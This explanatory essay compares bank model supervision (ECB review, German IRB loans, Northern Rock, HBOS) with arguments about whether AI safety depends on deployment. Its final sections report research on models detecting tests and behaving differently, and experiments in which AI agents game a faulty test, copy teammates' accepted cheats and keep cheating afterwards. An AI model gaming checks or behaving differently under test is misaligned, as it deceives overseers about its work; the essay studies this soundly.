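The 12% doesn't measure how much the models had understated risk, because it combines the effects of limitations with those of model changes that banks had asked the ECB to approve, which can raise or lower capital requirements. It also leaves out the effect of obligations, which the ECB says it can't estimate in advance because it depends on how each bank chooses to comply. Improvements that banks made before the inspectors arrived aren't counted either. The ECB newsletter article *The targeted review of internal models* notes that some banks had worked on their models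 in preparation.

The prospect of an investigation also affected which models banks put forward. Some withdrew requests to approve a material change once they realised the new model wouldn't meet the requirements, and others asked to give up certain internal models and return to simpler approaches. The ECB doesn't attribute these decisions to the use test in particular.

### Did the models matter more than their use?

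Judging by the totals, how banks used their models seems fairly unimportant. The general review produced fewer than 1% of all findings, and its binding measures rarely affected the estimates directly. The ECB regards the general requirements as "secondary drivers" of variation in risk-weighted assets, compared with banks' modelling choices, but acknowledges that it can't demonstrate this.

The ECB's view is plausible. An error in calculating a default rate can change the capital requirement for every loan in a portfolio, whereas leaving PDs out of an early warning system doesn't change any loan's requirement. But the totals are weak evidence for this view. A team will find more faults by examining a few models for 14 weeks than by sending a questionnaire and making a short visit. The ECB also chose the modelling topics for investigation because it expected them to contribute most to unwarranted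 variation in capital, and the €275 billion doesn't include the decisions from the general review.

Supervisors might also care about more than variation in capital. If every bank neglected its outdated ratings in the same way, their figures could be comparable and still be wrong. A bank whose managers don't understand its ratings may make bad loans without any unusual change in its calculated capital.

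Debt recovery was among the areas where banks most often neglected their estimates, and inspectors found severe faults most often in loss given default (LGD), the estimate most relevant to recovery. This pattern fits the theory behind the use test. Perhaps the LGD models were worse because the people who collected debts had never needed them to be accurate.

An obvious alternative explanation is that LGD is harder to estimate. A bank can count its defaults after a year, but it may need many years to learn how much it will recover from them. The published totals don't show whether the banks that didn't use their estimates in debt recovery had worse LGD models. The ECB could test this by comparing the two sets of results bank by bank. If the banks that did use their estimates didn't have better ones, the case for treating use as evidence of quality would be weaker.

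### What each kind of check can find

A loan officer would almost certainly miss the averaging error. A PD that is about 11% too low looks reasonable, and as with the 1,000 borrowers in the previous section, chance could hide the extra defaults for years. An inspector who recalculates the default rate from the bank's records can find the error immediately. A loan officer would be just as likely to miss a PD based only on good years, which an inspector could also find from the records. In a hypothetical example from the ECB, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–17 but only 0.8% over 2013–17. A bank that used only the later period would see defaults match its PDs until the next recession.

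Validation typically tests only the ratings that the model has produced, so a model can pass even though the bank may have unrated loans, borrowers whose ratings are years old, or a recovery department that works from different figures. A supervisor finds these problems by following loans through the bank. An authority that approved only the model would have no reason to look for them.

Overrides of the model's ratings need both kinds of check. Overrides matter most for loans to large companies and other banks, where defaults are rare and ratings depend heavily on judgement. The ECB investigated models for such loans at 48 banks and found that 35% had no dedicated framework for monitoring overrides and 53% had set no maximum acceptable override rate. About half had set no limit on how far staff could move a rating in the borrower's favour.

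Suppose a bank's staff override 30% of the model's ratings. A supervisor who looks only at use will see that staff often reject the model's output, but not whether they are right to do so. A validator who tests only the model's original ratings will miss the accuracy of the final ones, which the bank uses to calculate its capital. To find out whether the overrides make the ratings more or less accurate, someone has to compare the ratings' accuracy before and after the changes. According to the ECB, 32% of banks did not monitor this.

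## Where the use test failed

Most of the faults the ECB's inspectors found could have been honest mistakes. But a bank might know that a borrower is risky, charge a high interest rate, and still report a low probability of default (PD) to its supervisor. The Basel Committee designed the use test to prevent this by making banks rely on the estimates they report. Loan data from Germany suggest that large banks there did it anyway, using models that supervisors had approved.

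### How German banks rated the same borrowers

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 applied to use the IRB approach, but these were large banks that made about half the loans.

The 45 banks couldn't switch all their loans at once, so each gave its supervisor a plan for moving its loan portfolios to the new approach one at a time within five years. The supervisor examined the models for each portfolio and withheld approval until it was satisfied.

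So for several years the same bank had two kinds of loans. The capital requirement for its IRB loans depended on the bank's own PDs. Regulators prescribed the risk weights for its "standardised" loans, which were still waiting for approval to move to IRB. The bank reported PDs for both, but a low PD reduced the capital requirement only for the IRB loans.

Behn and colleagues compared the two groups using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012.

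| Average, 2008–12 | IRB loans | Standardised loans |
|---|---|---|
| PD reported by the bank | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Risk weight under the IRB formula | 49% | 59% |

Banks gave the IRB loans lower PDs than the standardised loans, but the IRB loans defaulted more often. The PDs on IRB loans were too low in all five years, through both a recession and a recovery. The same banks' PDs on standardised loans were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

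These averages could mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrowers. In their main test, Behn and colleagues therefore compared PDs for companies that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks in the same year, where one bank had already moved the loan to the IRB approach and another hadn't. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, but the PD was 22 to 29% lower at the bank where it determined capital. The gap remained after they controlled for differences between banks in each year.

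The median probability of default was 0.38%. If that is 22% too low, the true figure is 0.49% and the bank should hold 12.5% more capital. If it is 29% too low, the true figure is 0.54% and the bank should hold 17.5% more.

Interest rates showed the opposite pattern. Banks charged more on IRB loans than on standardised loans, even to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the loans were risky and didn't report it.

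They also estimated that the IRB loans would have needed €34.7 billion more capital if banks had used actual default rates instead of their PDs, an increase of 76% in the requirement for the unsecured part of the loans. (The ECB's later investigations across the euro area added about €22 billion to capital requirements.) Most of the shortfall, €24.4 billion, came from the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs. Banks reported an average PD of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% of them defaulted. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, while the actual default rate implied €6.10.

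This calculation is rough, because a PD is supposed to be a long-run average and five years that include a recession may not be typical. But a recession can't explain why the same banks' PDs were about right on their standardised loans.

### Why were the PDs too low?

Behn and colleagues found no significant change in a bank's PD for an existing borrower after the loan moved to the IRB approach. Their results don't support the suspicion that banks simply lowered the PDs of existing borrowers once capital requirements depended on them.

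The problem was in new lending. By 2009, the PDs on IRB loans made in the year after the reform underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the PDs on IRB loans made in the year before it. By 2010, the difference was about one percentage point. There was no such difference between standardised loans made in the year before the reform and those made in the year after.

A bank that lowered its risk estimates for all its existing borrowers at once would attract its supervisor's attention. Giving a new borrower a generous rating is much safer, because the supervisor has no earlier figure to compare it with. Company ratings depend partly on judgements, such as how good the management is. A loan officer who doubts a new borrower's managers can leave those doubts out of the rating without altering the approved model.

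One less damning explanation is that banks made honest estimates but tended to win the customers whose risk they had underestimated. Suppose three banks estimate a company's PD at 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5%, and the truth is 0.4%. The bank with the lowest estimate offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the credit register records a PD of 0.3%. Economists call this the winner's curse. It is a particular problem for the use test because it happens only when banks use their PDs to choose and price loans.

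The winner's curse fits the finding that existing borrowers' PDs didn't fall. It fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that wins business through optimism should charge less than its rivals. But the interest rates are weaker evidence than the PDs, because the register doesn't record them. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from loan balances and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations of loans.

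For the same company in the same year, IRB banks with less capital reported lower PDs than IRB banks with more. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. It is hard to see why a winner's curse would be worse at banks that are short of capital, so banks' interest in saving capital probably explains at least part of the gap.

Another possibility is that banks chose which models to put forward. Supervisors usually check a model by comparing its average PD with the default rate across a whole portfolio. A model can pass that check and still save capital, because the capital formula is steepest at low PDs. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to safe companies with a true PD of 0.4% and €100 million to riskier ones with a true PD of 2%. With the formula and the other inputs from the earlier example, two models give these results:

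| | Accurate model | Skewed model |
|---|---|---|
| PD of safe companies | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| PD of riskier companies | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Average PD | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Required capital | €14.2 million | €12.9 million |

The skewed model predicts the right number of defaults overall and lowers required capital by 9%. Behn and colleagues found that the underestimates were worst for the safest borrowers, which is consistent with skewed models. But skew can't be the whole explanation, because the banks' PDs were also too low on average.

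Banks on the advanced version of the IRB approach, which estimate loss given default (LGD) as well as PD, had lower risk weights and higher losses than banks on the foundation version. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting PDs they knew to be wrong because frequent overrides attract a supervisor's attention. If that were so, the banks with more freedom should have done better.

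Behn and colleagues did not measure compliance with the use test. They had no data on whether loan officers relied on the PDs, so they couldn't tell whether banks that used their PDs more had more accurate ones. But their results show that approval, which required three years' prior use, didn't keep PDs accurate once capital depended on them.

Supervisors also lacked the most useful evidence. According to Behn and colleagues, they did not observe the interest rates on individual loans, so they couldn't check whether a bank's prices matched its estimated probabilities of default. They also assessed models one at a time, which left them fewer defaults to compare with each model's predictions.

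### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Heavier reliance on ratings also strengthens the temptation for sales staff to inflate them.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl found this in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), which examined about 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. Loan officers entered facts about each customer, and the bank's model turned them into a rating. Customers whose rating missed a cut-off didn't get a loan. The officers' pay depended on how much they lent, and they could change the entries and run the model again. The bank's system recorded each attempt.

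Officers made more attempts at rating a loan when its first rating fell short of the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default. Some of the changes may have been honest corrections, but honest mistakes should be about as common just above the cut-off as just below it, and correcting them shouldn't produce worse loans.

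This bank would have had strong evidence that its ratings played an essential role, because it used them to decide who could borrow. If it had used them only to calculate capital, the officers would have had no reason to alter the entries.

The effect on a PD can be substantial. Suppose 1,000 customers belong in the grade just above the cut-off, and 2% of them default. Officers then move up 200 customers from below the cut-off, and 4% of those default. The grade now has 28 defaults among 1,200 customers, or 2.3%, so a PD of 2% is about 14% too low.

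If officers had always behaved like this, the bank's past default rates would already include the effect and its PDs could be right on average. The PDs can become wrong when officers change their behaviour after the model is built, for example because the bank raises the cut-off or pays larger bonuses. A validator who tests the model on old data won't see the change, but someone who looks at the record of repeated attempts could see it within weeks.

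### Northern Rock

On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, gave the mortgage lender Northern Rock permission to use the IRB approach. In September the bank needed emergency funding from the Bank of England, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The *Fifth Report* of the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, describes the withdrawals as the first run on a UK bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee mainly blamed the directors for a reckless business model that relied too much on wholesale funding (money borrowed from financial markets rather than from savers).

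The FSA's permission concerned the risk that borrowers would default. PDs and LGDs don't measure whether the bank's own lenders will keep lending to it. Northern Rock could have run out of cash even if its PDs had been perfect and it had used them for every mortgage.

Permission can even weaken a bank in this position, because a lower capital requirement lets it pay more to its shareholders. Northern Rock planned to pay an interim dividend of £60 million that October, 30% more than the year before. Property Week reported that MPs called on the bank to abandon the payment.

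Northern Rock had also published false figures about its borrowers. Staff in its debt management unit felt under pressure to keep reported arrears at half the industry average, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2010) to Richard Barclay, the manager responsible for the unit. One way they did this was to count some of the worst loans as neither arrears nor repossessions. These were loans where the bank had obtained an order to repossess the home but hadn't yet taken possession.

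By January 2007, 1,917 loans had disappeared in this way. According to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2010) to David Baker, the bank's deputy chief executive, the bank reported that 0.42% of its loans were in arrears, when the figure with the missing loans was 0.68%. The industry average was 0.89%. If the bank had instead counted the missing loans as repossessions, it would have reported 2,579 repossessions rather than 662.

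Staff also misused a legitimate practice called capitalisation, in which a lender adds missed payments to the loan and the customer repays them over the rest of its term. A capitalised loan no longer counted as in arrears. Staff capitalised an average of 6,870 loans a month by hand, and the FSA concluded that a significant proportion probably broke the bank's own policies. Internal auditors warned of weak controls in July 2007 but classed the risk as moderate. The misuse continued until March 2008.

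Baker learned about the missing loans in December 2006. He didn't tell the chief executive or the risk committee, because he thought a member of staff would lose their job. Instead, he agreed to clear the backlog over six months. In January 2007 he told investors and analysts that the bank's repossessions were exceptionally low. The FSA later fined him £504,000 and banned him from the industry.

The bank's interim accounts in July 2007 still left out 828 loans, so its figures were wrong when the FSA approved its models. It isn't clear whether the false figures affected the application. The FSA used them as an indicator of the bank's loan quality, but didn't connect them with the IRB permission in its findings against Baker. A colleague had assured Baker that the bank's bad-debt provisions took proper account of the missing loans, which suggests that some internal records still treated them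 as bad. Whether the models counted these defaults would have depended on whether the bank built them from those records or from the arrears reports.

This case fits poorly with the theory behind the use test. Staff falsified the arrears figures because managers, investors and the regulator all paid attention to them.

### HBOS and the time of its supervisors

The British bank HBOS sought emergency funding on 1 October 2008. Unlike Northern Rock, it had made enormous losses on its loans. A parliamentary commission estimated that losses in three of its divisions would have made it insolvent even without its funding problems (UK Parliament, *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”*, 2013). This time credit risk was the right risk to examine, and FSA staff had spent years examining HBOS's credit models.

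The most detailed account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FCA and the PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA. It describes a supervision team of 5.5 to seven full-time equivalent staff, who also dealt with the bank's insurance business and its treatment of customers. The FSA's credit risk specialists could have helped them, but spent almost all their time on Basel II. Between 2004 and 2007, specialists made 14 detailed visits to review HBOS's models. In 2006 alone, the FSA held 21 Basel II meetings with the bank's corporate lending division.

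None of this shows how much of their time supervisors spent on models. In September 2006 the FSA's executive committee heard a forecast that one part of Basel II, the assessment of extra capital for risks outside the basic formula, would take 10 to 15% of supervisors' time the following year. That isn't an estimate of the time spent on models. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that the committee had discussed how much of the FSA's resources Basel II was using.

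The model reviews were a poor substitute for examining the loans. Specialists looked at whether HBOS could build and validate models of probability of default and loss given default, mainly from historical data. They didn't generally read individual loan files or look at how much borrowers owed compared with the value of their property. One specialist told the investigators that "we were not looking for the traditional risk measures".

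Supervisors nevertheless assumed that the reviews would cover a lot. In 2006 the FSA cut its formal list of problems for HBOS to fix from 20 to eight. It moved several concerns about how the bank graded and approved loans into the Basel II programme or into routine meetings, which had no formal deadlines. The supervision team had already noticed the bank's heavy lending on commercial property and the weaknesses in its credit ratings, but without a conventional review of the loans it didn't recognise how serious these risks were.

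Hartley (2013), in *FSA like a 'dog barking up wrong tree' on HBOS*, reports that the parliamentary commission accused the FSA of "supervisory neglect" of the quality of HBOS's assets. The FCA and PRA are more cautious about blaming Basel II. They agree the framework took time that supervisors could have used better, but point out that the FSA might never have hired the extra specialists if it hadn't needed them to review models.

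The use test did warn supervisors about HBOS. In June 2006 the FSA told the bank that it needed to make significant progress in showing that it met the test. The corporate division had traditionally relied on the judgement of senior staff for lending decisions, a practice the test should reveal. A year later the FSA declined to approve the bank's models until it had done more work. HBOS was unusual among the large British banks in receiving this kind of decision, which the FSA called "minded to grant".

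HBOS's chairman, Lord Stevenson, complained to the chairman of the FSA. An internal review upheld the decision, but in September 2007 the FSA approved the models on condition that the bank did further work and applied minimum values to some estimates. HBOS calculated that the FSA's requirements would add £5.9 billion to its risk-weighted assets. At the end of the year the FSA still hadn't fully checked whether the bank had met the conditions, and was relying partly on the bank's own assurance.

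Supervisors treated the division's difficulties as problems with data and modelling. The FCA and PRA suggest that a more sceptical team might have asked whether these were signs of wider failings in how the bank managed risk. If a bank can't show that its lending decisions depend on its ratings, a supervisor should ask what they do depend on, and helping the bank improve its models doesn't answer that question.

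HBOS also lent very large amounts to single borrowers. In June 2007 its 30 largest corporate exposures totalled £32 billion, and the largest was £2.3 billion. The IRB formula assumes that a bank has spread its loans widely, so accurate PDs wouldn't have solved this problem. The FSA required £0.8 billion of extra capital for concentrated lending, but a default by the largest borrower would have cost £1.15 billion if half the money were lost.

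### Limits on models and a floor under capital

In 2017 the Basel Committee completed reforms that reduced how much banks can gain from their own estimates. Banks may no longer use the advanced version of the IRB approach for loans to other financial institutions or to companies with annual revenue above €500 million. They can still estimate the PDs of these borrowers but must take LGDs from the regulator. They can't use the IRB approach at all for shares.

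The Committee also raised the minimum PD for most loans from 0.03% to 0.05% and wrote more detailed rules on how banks make their estimates. It also introduced an *output floor*: a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be if it used the prescribed risk weights for everything.

The minimum PD would have done little to reduce the German shortfall. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, banks reported an average PD of 0.06%, already above the new minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

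The output floor is more powerful. A typical unrated company had a prescribed risk weight of 100%, which means €8 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending. If the floor applied to each loan separately, the requirement would be at least €5.80. That is far more than the €1.90 that German banks needed for their apparently safest loans, and close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied.

But the floor applies to the bank's total, so high risk weights on some loans can offset very low ones on others. When HBOS moved to Basel II, the average risk weight on its mortgages fell from 50% to about 15% under its models, but its corporate loans averaged 119%. Its total risk-weighted assets fell only from £331 billion to £309 billion, about 93% of the old figure. The older rules weren't the same as today's prescribed weights, but on these numbers a floor of 72.5% would probably have made no difference.

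Where the floor applies, a bank gains nothing by reducing its PDs further. It may also lose nothing by correcting a PD that is too low, since its capital requirement stays at the floor. The floor therefore weakens the incentive to cheat without relying on supervisors to detect cheating.

### Might models still be better than simple rules?

Behn and colleagues think simpler rules, with less discretion for banks, could work better. They doubt supervisors could solve the problem by supplying the models themselves, because banks would still change their behaviour once they knew the rules. But they don't claim the reform did more harm than good overall. It may have improved the allocation of credit, and banks that adopted the IRB approach increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks.

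Simple rules can also encourage riskier lending. Under the first Basel agreement, a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. Since the weak company paid more interest, banks had a reason to prefer it. The FCA and PRA say this gave banks like HBOS, which tended to lend to riskier companies, an inappropriate advantage.

HBOS's corporate models seriously underestimated risk. Even so, they produced an average risk weight of 119%, while most of the loans would have had a weight of 100% under the prescribed weights. The models therefore led to a higher capital requirement for these loans. For the bank's mortgages, by contrast, the move to models reduced the capital requirement by £5.8 billion.

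The German results also contain some support for models. The models supervisors had approved were better than unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. Their main fault was that their PDs were too low. The same banks produced reasonable PDs for standardised loans, so they could evidently estimate risk when capital didn't depend on the estimates.

This suggests using banks' models mainly to rank borrowers, while regulators control the overall level of capital. The output floor does this crudely, and it leaves the use test with the narrower purpose of giving banks a reason to keep their rankings accurate.

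## The argument that safety depends on the deployment

Bank supervisors look at how a bank uses its models mainly to decide whether they can trust the estimates. Some writers on AI make a stronger claim, that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. As a case for approving deployments, the argument runs:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on the context in which people use it.
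2. Tests of a model alone do not capture that context.
3. Approval should therefore attach to the deployment.

### Why a model can't recognise a phishing email

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) defended both premises in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, a question about AI safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context.

Their main subject is misuse, and their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which isn't included in the model's input. So a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails.

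They see the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

The biology example depends partly on a judgement about the models of early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the information on making pathogens was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. A stronger model might help with the laboratory work too, and someone would have to test the model to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of testing. They want outside experts to explore what attackers could do with the newest models, so that defenders get an early warning.

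People who make this argument would put most defences at the points attackers target. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the text. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of queries one account has made, which is much more informative than looking at any single request.

This argument alone doesn't justify requiring approval for deployments, because some deployers, such as phishing gangs, won't apply for it. Approval can work only where the deployer is an identifiable organisation that might do harm by mistake or neglect, like the consumer lender with its rented model. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They also leave overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside the essay's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for understanding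 those harms. Loan officers who rely on flawed recommendations are in a very similar position.

The essay's exceptions are outputs that are harmful whatever the user does with them, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers block all intimate images anyway, and they think the trade-off is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a developer can sometimes prevent a harm inside the model even when the model lacks the context to recognise it, depending on how much legitimate use the refusal would block.

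### O'Keefe's reply

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe responded to this point two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with much of the essay but argued that it makes sense to intervene sometimes in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment. He thought that choosing the right place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding one or the other don't help.

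The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where someone can judge whether AI is safe, while O'Keefe asks where someone should act to make it safer. A painkiller's danger depends on who takes it and how much they take, but manufacturers fit child-resistant caps without knowing which homes have children. The caps are worth fitting because they are cheap and inconvenience adults only slightly.

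A more recent position paper, *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), supports a similar combination. It groups the ways of limiting a model's behaviour into controls on the training data, changes to the trained network, and filters and other guardrails around the finished system. Each can fail in its own way when used alone, so the paper recommends using them together.

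O'Keefe's point is about interventions, but it also matters for approval. If a developer relies on training to make a model refuse certain requests, somebody has to check that the refusals hold. The natural place to check is the model itself, because an examiner at the lender would have no reason to ask about pathogens.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Long before frontier AI existed, safety engineers assessed products in the setting where people would use them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this traditional practice "downstream" and gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before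 they approach.

"Upstream" safety is the work that frontier AI developers do on a model's general capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or to evade human control. McDermid and colleagues point out that these capabilities aren't hazards in the engineer's sense. A model that can act autonomously might produce pictures of cats or search for signs of cancer. From a downstream point of view, nobody can assess its risks or benefits without an application.

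A downstream engineer starts with a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm, and traces its possible causes back to individual faults. For the lender, one hazard is refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. The model might misread a payslip, or the credit-file tool might fetch another person's record. In either case, the applicant is harmed only if the loan officer also misses the mistake. The engineer then writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Because a safety case of this kind must specify the application and environment, nobody could write one for a model with no particular use.

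The car industry standard ISO 26262 allows engineers to analyse a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a manufacturer might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle, and the analyst has to consider every arrangement. A frontier model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a complete analysis of one out of context looks hopeless.

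But downstream engineers also need to know how the parts fail. One of their standard methods, failure modes and effects analysis, starts with the known faults of each component and works out how each fault would affect the whole system. McDermid and colleagues say that downstream safety requires being able to see the design, which is why developers do much of the analysis, under independent scrutiny. The lender can't see inside its rented model, so its safety case would have a large gap unless the developer, or someone else with access to the model, supplied evidence about how it fails.

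### The same model with different reviewers

Invented numbers for the lender illustrate the first premise. Suppose the model makes the wrong recommendation on 200 of 10,000 applications. Careful loan officers catch 60% of these errors, leaving 80 wrong decisions. Hurried officers using the same model catch only 20%, leaving 160, twice as many.

| | Model's errors | Share that officers catch | Errors left |
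|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officers | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| Hurried officers | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| Hurried officers, better model | 100 | 20% | 80 |

An authority that certified the model at an error rate of 2% could not tell the first two rows apart. The third row shows that halving the model's errors does as much good as replacing the hurried officers with careful ones, because the errors left are the model's errors multiplied by the share that the officers miss. How much the deployment matters therefore depends partly on the model. If the model made only two errors in 10,000 applications, the difference between careful and hurried officers would be less than one wrong decision.

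Even the 2% depends on who applies as well as on the model. Suppose the model errs on 1% of salaried applicants but 6% of self-employed ones, because it struggles with irregular income. A lender with 8,000 salaried applicants and 2,000 self-employed ones gets 80 errors from the first group and 120 from the second, for the original total of 200. At another lender, where half of the 10,000 applicants are self-employed, the same model makes 350 errors. A certificate that stated a single error rate would be accurate only for lenders whose customers resembled the people in the test.

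Officers can also add errors. If the careful officers wrongly overturn 1% of the model's 9,800 correct recommendations, they add 98 errors and raise the total from 80 to 178, more than the 160 left by hurried officers who never overturn a correct recommendation. The share of errors that officers catch is therefore not enough to judge a review process, just as a supervisor can't tell from a bank's override rate whether its overrides improve the ratings.

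### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

On the second premise, Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish a model's outputs from its outcomes. Testers measure outputs, such as benchmark scores and refusal rates, in controlled settings. Outcomes are the model's effects on people and institutions after deployment. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that capable models can increasingly detect a test and change their behaviour. If a model can tell a test from ordinary work, that is a reason to distrust tests of deployments too, and to favour monitoring real use over any test.

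*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents using six commercial models, and registered the designs in advance. Vaid counted each session in which a model submitted work as one agent.

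Each agent received a programming problem with a few visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer for that input.

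Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for most of the experiments. When agents using this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of four or 16, which worked over three rounds and could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. The file labelled code that passed the visible tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

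The jump from 7% to 94% isn't all due to the teammate. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this alone was enough to make many agents cheat. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Single agents who received the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence. A later experiment isolated the effect of the accepted cheats by changing how many the file contained:

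| Model | No cheats in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A tester who ran Luna alone would have found that it usually obeyed the rule, but nearly all of a company's Luna agents could have broken the rule when working in a team with a shared record.

Small details of the arrangement had large effects on how often agents cheated. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked well when the cheat had no label, and only 20% of agents cheated. When the file labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. An examiner who measured only how often the reviewer caught cheats would have missed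 that rejected cheats still led other agents to cheat.

Vaid also tested whether the habit lasted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Whether a company restarts its agents between tasks might therefore matter a good deal, though there would be no reason to mention this in a model's safety report.

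Larger groups gave mixed results. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, and no agent's work had a label. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The experiments support the second premise, because the same trained model behaved very differently in different surroundings. They don't show how often agents in real companies start cheating, because they cover only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

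Vaid's experiments also support the opposite view, that safety depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated in them. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A company could have prevented the cheating, at least on these tasks, by changing only the model. Vaid is cautious about ranking the models because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

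Vaid recommends that evaluators of frontier models let agents see the graded work of other agents. Tests of an agent working alone miss something important, but a developer could find some of it before it had any customers by testing the model in more realistic surroundings like these. The deployer must itself examine whatever the developer can't imitate or foresee, such as the lender's particular mix of applicants or the habits of its staff.

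### The school in Minab

A much graver case, with much poorer evidence, comes from the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) gives 123 children.

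American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that includes AI. O'Connor reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The school was among the sites hit in that opening bombardment.

American responsibility for the strike is fairly well established. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which a US official and a person familiar with the targeting said an initial investigation suggested the US military was responsible. An intelligence error probably caused the strike. O'Connor notes that several later press reports also cite US officials confirming American involvement, and that these reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

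The role of AI is much less clear. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. Despite the headline, the review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as one of three contributing factors, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

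The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Common Dreams, the Pentagon planned in October to hold the report back until after the November elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). Until the Pentagon releases the findings, outsiders can't tell whether the software proposed the school as a target, whether an AI model or an ordinary database supplied the outdated information, or what the people who approved the strike saw.

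If the press reports are right, the case supports the first premise. A model can process old intelligence correctly and still point to a building that has since become a school. A laboratory test of the model would use different data and staff, and would probably reveal nothing about either problem. ECB inspectors found a much milder version of the same fault at banks that didn't monitor loans with outdated ratings.

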